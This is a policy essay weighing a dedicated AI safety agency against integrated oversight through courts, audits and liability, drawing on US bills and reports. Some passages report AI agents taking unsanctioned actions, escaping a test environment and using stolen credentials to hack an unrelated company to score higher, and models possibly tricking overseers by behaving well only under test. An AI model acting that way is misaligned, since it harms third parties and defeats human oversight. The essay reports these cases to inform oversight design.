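# Dedicated AI safety agencies or integrated oversight: which better holds AI developers to account

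## What accountability means and how oversight can be organised

Overseeing AI developers means finding out what the companies that train AI models are doing, judging whether it is acceptable, and making them change course when it is not. Most of the debate concerns developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the focus is on these developers because training fixes a model's capabilities, and every product that runs on the model inherits them.

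Governments can organise oversight of AI developers in two broad ways. They can create a dedicated agency, a public body with its own staff, mandate and legal powers over AI. Or they can rely on an integrated system, in which existing regulators, courts, auditors, legislatures and the press share the work and someone judges how well the whole system performs. Supporters of both approaches say they want accountability, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

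### What accountability is

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defined it narrowly as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a single journalist.

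A hypothetical case shows what each part does. A developer releases a model even though its testers had warned in a memo that it was good at breaking into hospital networks. A month later, someone uses it to break into one, and an AI commission takes up the case.

If the developer has no duty to explain itself, the commission may get only a blog post about the company's commitment to safety. If the developer must file a report but the commission cannot ask questions, the developer can describe the tests and leave out the memo. If the commission can ask questions but has no authority to judge, it can read the memo but cannot rule on what the developer did. If it can judge but its judgment has no consequences, the model can stay on sale even after the commission calls the release reckless. If there is no commission, the developer could publish the whole memo and still not have to answer to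 anyone in particular. Bovens therefore distinguishes transparency from accountability, because published information helps a forum such as the commission but does not create one.

A forum also needs standards to judge against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, builds on Bovens and lists standards as a separate element, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications. Under the framework, there is no accountability relation if any of the five is missing.

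Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction", though, since ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to formally punish anyone. The consequence also need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI and says more bluntly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens's view is probably more useful for AI oversight, because the body that discovers a problem need not be the one that acts on it, as long as somebody does.

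Governments can also fail to hold developers to account by imposing consequences without clear standards or a process for applying them. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and later lifted them after informal negotiations (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding access company by company with no law or process behind them (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If she is right, the government used its power over the developer without giving it a known standard to meet.

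Bovens wrote about public officials, who spend public money and use delegated public power. Private companies ordinarily do neither, but his definition still applies to them, since he counts courts as forums even though they never delegated anything to the people they judge. Accountability in his sense concerns past conduct, whereas control is a wider idea that includes orders and rules issued in advance. A licence, meaning official approval that a developer needs before it trains or releases a model, is mainly control. It also involves account-giving when the developer has to defend its plans to get the licence. Bovens allows for this, noting that parliamentary committees can make ministers justify a position before they negotiate on it.

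### What an overseer has to do

In *Regulating Everything*, the legal scholar Colin Scott divides any regulatory regime into norms, ways of monitoring behaviour, and ways of correcting it. A finer division is more useful for analysing oversight of AI developers, because different bodies tend to be good at different parts of it.

- **Obtain information.** The overseer has to learn what a model can do and what the company knew about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes present oversight as mainly retrospective and dependent on material that the regulated company supplies. In the United States in July 2026, outside evaluators saw frontier models only at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
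- **Set standards.** Somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommended that governments start with broad duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level.
- **Test compliance.** The same paper suggests safety cases (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe to deploy), tests for dangerous capabilities, and governance audits that check a company's claims about itself.
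- **Order corrections.** This can mean extra tests before release, closer monitoring, or suspending a model that is already on the market.
- **Punish.** Fines are the usual tool. In some industries the overseer can also shut a firm out of the market.
- **Compensate victims.** This falls mostly to the courts, through lawsuits.

Failure at one task makes the others harder. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing and safety measures inside AI labs makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish liability after harm. A hospital that cannot find out about the testers' memo will struggle to show that the developer was careless.

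A single body rarely does all six. According to Scott, legislatures or ministers commonly write the rules, agencies monitor, and courts impose formal sanctions. He singles out the United States as the exception because it routinely gives independent agencies all three powers. "An AI agency" can therefore mean a much stronger body in the United States than in Ireland, and arguments for or against one in either country do not automatically apply in the other.

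### Institutes that advise and regulators that compel

Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test and study advanced models. Most are not regulators, though people sometimes talk about them as if they were.

Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, offer a three-part test for whether a relationship is regulatory: one organisation tries to shape another's behaviour, stands at arm's length from it, and has official authority to scrutinise it and seek changes in what it does. They devised the test for bodies that oversee government departments, but it can be applied to oversight of other organisations too. An institute that examines models by invitation and sends its comments to the developer stands at arm's length and may have considerable influence, but it cannot insist on seeing the model, and the developer can ignore its advice.

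In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, which do not include the United States or China, governments created almost every evaluation body without the power to act on its findings. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Thomas describes as a nonregulatory standards body.

Institutes can still support accountability by recording events that a forum would otherwise not know to ask about. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action. On Bovens's account, an institute can work as an audit office does, provided that a regulator, court or legislature backs it. An assessment of any institute should therefore check who, if anyone, has to act when it reports a bad result.

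### The range of designs

In June 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, set out many of the trade-offs in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo*. The memo compares three forms a new AI authority could take: a standalone agency, an office inside an existing department, and a unit in the Executive Office of the President. Later proposals add two designs in which private organisations would do much of the work.

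A standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place, and its staff would not have to divide their attention between AI and an older mission. SCSP also warned that the agency could draw activity away from regulators who know their own sectors, duplicate their reviews, or lead them to rubber-stamp whatever it had already approved. SCSP expected it to be the most expensive option to set up and to take longer. A shorter companion sheet, SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, says a new agency could adapt more quickly to technical change but might struggle to attract and keep qualified staff.

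An office inside an existing department, such as Commerce or the Federal Trade Commission, saves money and time and can use that department's legal powers. It also takes on the department's habits, and other departments may not accept it as neutral. Thomas proposes a version of this, a supervisor built from CAISI's testing staff that would stay within Commerce but be separated from the standards institute.

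Under coordination, existing bodies keep their powers and a unit or committee is added to coordinate their work. SCSP's White House unit is one example. It could not regulate, which would push decisions towards regulators with sector knowledge, but it also could not require independent agencies to follow its guidance. Thomas says American multi-agency committees have proved cumbersome. Still, most governments already rely on older bodies. Four in five of the governance bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI.

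SCSP started from the view that governments should regulate AI by sector and outcome, so its authority would mostly have identified and reviewed high-consequence uses of AI, which is a different job from overseeing the companies that train frontier models. The worry about duplication is strong for a diagnostic tool, which a health regulator understands better than any AI agency would. It looks weaker for a model's general skill at writing code for cyberattacks, which no sector regulator is obviously responsible for. The memo also offers only arguments, with no evidence of how comparable bodies had performed.

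An industry body under public supervision has become the most discussed American option. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Thomas describes the model, firms must belong to the body, industry funds it, and its rules bind members with the force of law. The public supervisor can direct or veto what the body does. In his version for AI, independent governors would outnumber those from industry, and the supervisor could impose its own rule if the body delayed.

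His case rests heavily on speed and on pay, since Congress does not let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers cost. He concedes that Congress could in theory give a direct regulator the same freedoms. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds a legal argument for such bodies: American agencies face growing procedural burdens, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI body of this type under the SEC.

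The Cato Institute (2026) notes that these bodies can investigate members, fine them and expel them from the market. It also describes how, in finance, authority moved over time from the private body to the federal agency behind it, so a country that chooses this design to avoid an agency may gradually end up with something close to one.

The remaining design uses licensed private assessors, which some proposals call independent verification organisations. An assessor is an outsider that examines a developer and decides whether to certify it, whereas an industry body is made up of developers who help to write its rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers could opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. This would increase testing but reduce compensation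 through the courts, two of the tasks described above.

The designs can differ in their enforcement powers as well as their structure. An agency with no power to fine could easily be weaker than an industry body that can expel its members. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists voluntary certification, penalties and licensing as tools that governments could combine, and argues that self-regulation alone is probably not enough for frontier models.

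### Why the two sides are not opposites

An integrated oversight system is a set of institutions that can include an agency. Even SCSP's standalone agency would have passed cases on to sector regulators, and the courts and the press continue to operate alongside any agency.

Someone who assesses the whole system may also conclude that it needs an agency. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores the existence of a dedicated oversight body and the quality of coordination between government bodies separately, so a country can do well on one and badly on the other. Actual proposals mix different forms of oversight. A discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026 combined published safety frameworks, twice-yearly independent audits and incident reports to federal regulators, according to Tech Policy Press.

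People still disagree about what to build next and who takes the blame when oversight fails. Advocates of a dedicated agency want one body that cannot shift responsibility to another. Scott makes the best general argument against this, which is that people overstate what agencies can do and that a new one raises expectations it often cannot meet. Bovens warns of too little accountability, but also of too much, where an actor answers to many forums that apply different criteria and reach different verdicts. An agency could reduce that confusion by taking the lead, or add to it by becoming another forum.

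### Where the two sides differ on the facts

Much of the choice between a dedicated agency and integrated oversight depends on questions that evidence can at least narrow, such as how new agencies perform. The case for a dedicated agency relies on a new body hiring experts, getting access to models and using its powers before the technology has moved on. Scott reports that research across many countries suggests regulators use formal sanctions sparingly even when they have them. He attributes this largely to pragmatism about limited resources, so sparing use does not prove that regulators have failed.

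The two sides also disagree about how much existing law covers. If consumer, liability and security law already let officials question developers and stop dangerous releases, a dedicated agency adds less. If those laws apply mostly to businesses that use AI, a coordinator would have few existing powers over developers to coordinate. The sample of jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues supports the second view. Binding duties there fall mainly on deployers, purchasers and platforms, and none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. But the sample excludes the United States, where most of these developers are based.

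Integrated oversight depends on whether someone can assess a developer's governance as a whole, and whether audits change what companies do rather than just generate paperwork. Neither is certain. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and no wider set of standards for turning an evaluator's findings into changes in how companies deploy their systems. A dedicated agency would face the same measurement problem, so that problem counts against integrated oversight only if an agency could solve it faster.

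A regulator also needs independence, which it can lose through regulatory capture, when it ends up serving the industry it oversees. Thomas argues that American agencies have lost much of their formal protection because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, and he looks to a private non-profit board for protection instead. Nguyen and colleagues are wary of industry funding, which they compare to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. They add that public governors may not fully solve the problem, since the governors' own conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull a board away from public priorities.

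## The case for a dedicated AI safety agency

People who want a dedicated agency usually begin by arguing that courts act only after the damage is done, and that general-purpose regulators understand frontier models too poorly to act much sooner. They add that each regulator covers only part of what a model can do, so there may be no single regulator responsible for a serious failure. They propose one agency with its own experts and the power to stop a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. Their usual template is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it.

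### How the proposal developed

The idea of a dedicated AI agency is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt published the law review article "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for a new agency at a Senate hearing in 2023. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The federal government later grew more worried about overregulation and opposed US states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

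Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also made the case in 2023, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said that existing laws contain no exception for AI. Wheeler agreed, but pointed out that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. He expected regulators working sector by sector to deal with particular effects of AI without producing a national policy. The agency he proposed would hire well-paid experts, identify a risk, bring in industry specialists to help write a code of conduct, and punish companies that broke it.

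Wheeler's agency would not have issued licences. He thought slowing AI development was as futile as stopping the sun from rising, and he wanted oversight without industrial-era micromanagement.

Several proposals from 2026 reflect much more concern about speed. In June, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a body like the federal commissions that regulate nuclear power and energy. In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. According to *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safeguards.

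### Expertise and the power to act early

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the argument a more precise form. He proposes an agency with the mission of the FDA and the administrative design of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to gather consumer-protection powers that several regulators had held. Hilbert does not claim that algorithms are just like drugs or loans. He thinks the comparisons capture two properties that make a specialised agency necessary:

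- **Technical opacity.** Working out what a model does and why takes expertise that generalist courts lack.
- **Severity or scale of harm.** Some harms are so grave or so widespread that somebody needs the authority to prevent them, which lawsuits cannot supply.

Opacity is a problem for anyone who sues. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice, the patient's lawyers may be unable to trace the advice to a particular design decision, especially without access to the company's systems. But Hilbert also offers a remedy that would not require an agency. When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume that the system was defective and make the company prove that it took adequate care.

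Hilbert also thinks that outsiders can easily audit some of what matters. On one child-safety benchmark's test for emotional grooming and manipulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and the later GPT-5.4 dropped to 77%. Hilbert takes these swings as evidence that companies choose how safe their models are. If he is right, outsiders can measure how a model behaves without seeing how it works internally, and opacity alone does not show that a country needs a new regulator.

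The case for an agency depends more on the premise that the harms are severe. Lawsuits that link chatbots to psychosis and suicide take years, and Hilbert calculates from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT meanwhile handles about two million messages a week that indicate psychosis or mania. Lawsuits are even less adequate for the disasters that worry frontier-safety advocates, because no court can compensate the dead and a company might not have enough money to pay the survivors.

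Hilbert cites airport screening as evidence that prevention works. After the United States introduced it in 1973, hijackings fell from dozens a year to almost none. Officials could measure that drop because hijackings had been frequent. An agency trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe would have no earlier cases to compare against, so even if it did its job perfectly, it could struggle to show that it had achieved anything.

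Hilbert's other main statistic is weaker evidence about frontier models than it might seem. A meta-analysis he led of 151 audits found that about 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful, and he compares this with the defect rates that trigger federal oversight of food and drugs. Yet he would leave entertainment recommenders to the ordinary courts and require approval before release only for some systems with significant or severe consequences. His article is mostly about liability, and he thinks existing legal doctrines are sufficient for most cases and wants an agency to handle the rest.

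Governments already employ some of the necessary experts at their AI safety institutes. Hilbert objects that the institutes cannot enforce anything, while the regulators with strong powers each cover only a narrow area, such as hiring discrimination or medical devices. The expertise argument therefore supports giving one agency both the expertise and the enforcement powers.

Some of that knowledge is also secret. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This supports a public evaluator over a private one, but it does not particularly support creating a new one. Gottheimer would give the work to the National Security Agency (NSA).

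### One body to answer for failure

Members of Congress have proposed different departments to deal with dangerous models. A 2025 bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would put testing in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Gottheimer chose the NSA, with the Commerce Department writing the regulations. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model slowed or shut down, according to Kyler.

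Supporters of an agency can reasonably see this as a sign that no existing body is responsible for the problem. If all these bills became law and a model then caused a disaster, the Department of Energy could say that it only ran the tests, and the Department of Homeland Security could say that nobody had warned it. If there were one lead agency, Congress would know which officials to call to testify.

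The choices may also be scattered because several departments each have useful expertise, which would weaken the case for a dedicated agency. The NSA understands cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A new agency would have to rely on these departments for their knowledge, and they would keep part of the responsibility.

The case for an agency is strongest when the alternative is letting companies decide whether to release their own models. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) accepts that people saw this as an attempt to be responsible, but argues that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge. She also criticises government review that has no consequences and objects to letting companies help design the reviews they will face.

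### How a licensing system would work

Many supporters want the agency to issue licences. Congress has not enacted a licensing system for AI, but recent proposals contain the parts of one.

A licensing system first needs a rule for who must have a licence. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power.

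Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed licensing AI companies as well as risky models. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and smaller ones to get one from a new federal authority. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear how many businesses would need a charter.

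The developer then submits evidence. Hawley and Blumenthal would make it hand over code, training data, model weights and architectural details on request. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November 2026 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. If the developer in the earlier hypothetical had faced such a duty, officials would probably have seen its testers' warning about hospital networks before the release.

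During the review, officials test the model and check the developer's claims. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government misses the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

Under that default, an understaffed reviewer lets everything through, whereas without it the reviewer would hold everything up, which is what developers fear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US testing body, and concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity. But the Institute also says that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be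 faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

After the review, the agency approves the model, refuses it or attaches conditions. Gottheimer's bill mostly relies on conditions, since developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations to release a model.

Who bears the burden of proof affects the decision to allow a model more than anything else. Under a licence, the developer has to persuade the agency that the model is safe enough. A draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers puts the burden on the government. According to the Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than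 50 people. A model's ability to break into hospital networks might never meet that test on its own, whereas a licensing agency could refuse the model because the developer couldn't answer its own testers' concerns.

A developer that is refused approval will probably sue. American courts no longer defer to agencies as they once did, and the AI Now Institute, which studied the FDA as a model for AI oversight, warns that judges also expect Congress to delegate clearly when an agency decides matters of vast economic and political significance. It advises Congress to give a new agency express power to interpret its own statute. Courts could still object that Congress had delegated too much.

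Oversight has to continue after approval, because developers keep changing their models. Gottheimer's bill would require a new NSA review whenever a developer substantially modifies a model. Jayapal's framework would require executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and would require companies to get a new charter every ten years.

Finally, the agency needs the power to withdraw approval. According to AI Now, the FDA can recall products, stop imports at the border and ban individuals or companies from the industry, permanently if necessary. Recall works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and a recall order to the developer won't retrieve those copies. For those models, the agency would have to rely almost entirely on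 its decision before release.

### The SAFE AI Act

The most ambitious bipartisan proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

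According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test each model before the company deployed it, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would rely on private verifiers for the testing.

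In ordinary licensing, the applicant compiles the evidence that the regulator reviews. Putting evaluators inside the company addresses this weakness, because an evaluator who works alongside the testers is more likely to hear about a worrying result before anyone decides how to describe it.

The draft also addresses the pace of development, which Hashim and colleagues say no earlier bill did directly. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build more capable successors and people gradually lose track of the process. CAISI could require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would probably be easier to enforce, since officials can count chips more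 reliably than measure capability.

At least one AI company accepts the general idea. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation. It would let the government block unsafe models and possibly make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, a position that rules out having an agency license such systems to make them safer.

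The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors therefore do not expect the regulator to catch every problem, and victims could still bring claims against developers when it missed one. States could also adopt stronger protections than the federal ones.

The biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. For comparison, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were three months apart by Hilbert's dates.

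A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, so some delay is hard to avoid, but that delay undercuts the promise of acting early. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop a model without yet having the evaluators who are supposed to know when that is justified.

The draft also complicates the case for a separate agency. Its regulator would be an office inside an existing department, and a political appointee would have the power to block a release. Supporters of a standalone agency could reasonably want more distance from the White House. But the draft provides for expert testing, binding standards and a veto without creating a new agency on the scale of the FDA, which suggests that a regulator's powers matter more than whether it is a separate agency.

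The prospects for a dedicated agency are uncertain. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate in November, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and they might also oppose an agency that took work away from the departments they oversee.

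### How well the comparison with drugs holds up

The FDA model is attractive because it gives the regulator leverage over companies. AI Now argues that many AI firms have grown so large that a fine from an agency like the FTC is little more than a routine expense. A company that cannot sell its product without approval has a much stronger reason to cooperate.

The comparison with the FDA is harder to apply because AI products are difficult to define. The FDA's authority begins when a company markets a drug, and AI Now finds no equally clear moment for AI. If authority began when a company built a system for internal use, Walmart would count as an AI company, but if it began only at sale, a developer could do a great deal before the agency could act. Many businesses also buy a model and adjust it, so the product that reaches the public may differ from the one the agency approved.

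Supporters usually reply that they want to license only a handful of frontier models, not companies like Walmart, and would use the amount of training computation as the dividing line. AI Now was sceptical in 2024. The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold was then just above the largest model in use, so it exempted every system that people were using, and AI Now thinks that risk depends closely on where and how people use a system. That objection is strong if the agency's job is to prevent biased hiring or bad medical advice. It is weaker for skill at cyberattacks, because a model has that skill wherever it is used.

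Evidence is a bigger difficulty. A drug trial tests whether a drug helps patients with a particular condition, and regulators have had decades to settle what counts as good evidence. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and evaluators have no settled science for judging it. Common Dreams reports warnings from AI company employees that the newest models may be learning to trick the people who oversee them. Unlike a drug, a model might recognize that it is being tested, and if it behaved well only then, it would defeat a review based on tests.

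Supporters' best answer is that good evidence will not appear until somebody can require it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill follows this reasoning. The Department of Energy would begin standardised tests within 90 days and use what it learned to draft a plan for permanent oversight. This seems sensible, but it means the first licensing decisions would rest on much weaker evidence than drug approvals do. An agency might therefore reject harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

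Some of the danger also arises before a model is submitted for approval, when an agency that only approves models for release would have no role. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring a model's hacking ability with its safety classifiers switched off. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, an unrelated company, taking roughly 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Hilbert describes the incident as an attempt to score higher on the evaluation.

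Supporters would start oversight earlier. The FDA's rules already cover drugs in clinical trials, well before they go on sale, and the SAFE AI draft covers internal deployment. Amodei's outline starts earlier still, with a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model. Earlier oversight answers much of the objection, but the regulator would have to monitor laboratories continuously as well as judge finished products. It would also have to monitor safety tests, because the July attack happened during one and a licensing law would require many more.

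## The case for integrated oversight through law, audit and public scrutiny

People oppose a dedicated AI agency for two quite different reasons. Some think existing agencies already have most of the powers they need, and that a new one would mainly add cost and delay. Others think oversight of AI developers is much too weak, but doubt that any single body could provide enough. They want auditors, courts, regulators, journalists and whistleblowers to check developers and make up for each other's failures.

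### The argument that existing agencies are enough

Christina Montgomery of IBM testified at the 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman called for a new agency, and she disagreed with him. In The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, she argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She thinks AI endangers society where people come into contact with it. She argued that a new AI agency would take years to create and would know nothing about railways, which the Federal Railroad Administration already understands. Montgomery wanted Congress to fund AI expertise at existing agencies and set up a central team to advise them without regulating anyone.

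The same year, the Federalist Society ran a commentary with a more theoretical argument, which the R Street Institute also published as *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. It argues that the usual reason to create an agency is specialisation. Engineers share core technical knowledge about AI, but judging its risks in policing takes different expertise from judging them in music, and dozens of agencies already have that expertise. The commentary also warns that leading AI companies would help design a new agency's rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs.

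Many in this camp also dislike mandatory audits. The commentary calls audits of algorithms inherently subjective and says many would be obsolete before they were finished. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), the policy analyst Hodan Omaar says American businesses should hire more AI developers, not more auditors and lawyers. She prefers voluntary frameworks.

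The point about expertise, like the FDA comparison, counts much more against an agency for every use of AI than against one for a handful of frontier models. Adam Thierer of R Street has also said it is crazy to think that none of the federal government's 2.1 million civilian employees is paying attention to AI. Some surely are, but paying attention to AI doesn't give them legal power over it. On the same panel, reported in TechTarget's *U.S. doesn't need a new AI regulator, experts argue*, Lee Tiedrich of Duke University said that existing laws have gaps and suggested that agencies review their own capacity before anyone decides on a new regulator.

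### How disclosure, audits and consequences fit together

The second camp starts from the view that accountability needs several institutions. Goodman (2024) gives the fullest official account in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*. She wrote it with staff of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency, after the agency received more than 1,400 public comments. She describes accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information and give outsiders access, independent evaluators use both to check the developers' claims, and courts, regulators and customers act on the findings.

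Each part makes the next more useful. When a company publishes a test result, auditors can check it and journalists can ask about it. An audit gives regulators evidence they could not easily gather themselves. The prospect of a fine or a lawsuit gives the company a reason to fix what the auditor found. Alan Davidson, who led the NTIA, wanted the government to require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, much as public companies need financial audits, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

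Audits can easily become the weak link. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit schemes in industries from organic food to nursing homes. They concluded that an outside audit may be little different from a company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope, and faces few demands afterwards. They recommend four institutions to prevent this:

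- **A national incident reporting system.** Anyone could report harm from an algorithm, which would tell auditors where to look.
- **An audit oversight board.** It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. The model is the board that Congress created to oversee company auditors after the Enron scandal.
- **Vetted access.** Approved auditors could test a system without taking a copy of it, as the US standards institute already does with facial recognition software.
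- **A registry of results.** Every audit would produce a report, with at least a summary available, so a company couldn't bury a bad one.

Incident reports help because auditors cannot look everywhere. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of the homes' next inspection. But some problems go unreported. People in low-income areas are less likely to report problems with their streets, and someone harmed by an algorithm may not know that one was used. Whistleblowers can reveal documents that auditors would not know to request because only the company's staff know they exist.

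Goodman drew on Raji and colleagues' work, but her report did not lead to a federal system of this kind. She expected some of the work on audit standards to happen under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Several parts of such a system have since reappeared in Congress, in the Trahan–Obernolte and SAFE AI drafts, so at the federal level it exists mainly as proposed legislation.

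### Liability as a form of oversight

Lawsuits compensate victims and, in theory, make companies more careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that would remove a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a developer that knew it would have to pay for that harm would buy the safeguard. This incentive works even if no official knows the safeguard exists, which is an advantage when companies understand their models better than regulators do.

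The incentive depends on victims being able to win in court. If they could prove only one case in three, the developer would expect to pay only about $3.3 million and would save money by skipping the safeguard. Goodman says people often cannot prove, or even recognise, that an AI system harmed them. Disclosure and audits would therefore make liability a stronger deterrent, even if no regulator read the results.

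Liability rules also matter. If victims must prove carelessness, a developer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable precautions. Under strict liability, victims need only show that the system caused the harm, which is easier for them but could punish a careful company. Goodman leaves the choice to courts, agencies and legislatures. Anthropic told the NTIA that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Other commenters wanted to divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that use their models, and auditors.

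The parts of the system can also work against each other. A company might commission an audit mainly to have something to show a judge. BSA, a software industry group, told the NTIA that companies would examine their systems less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. In the hospital case, the developer might tell its testers never to put a warning in writing.

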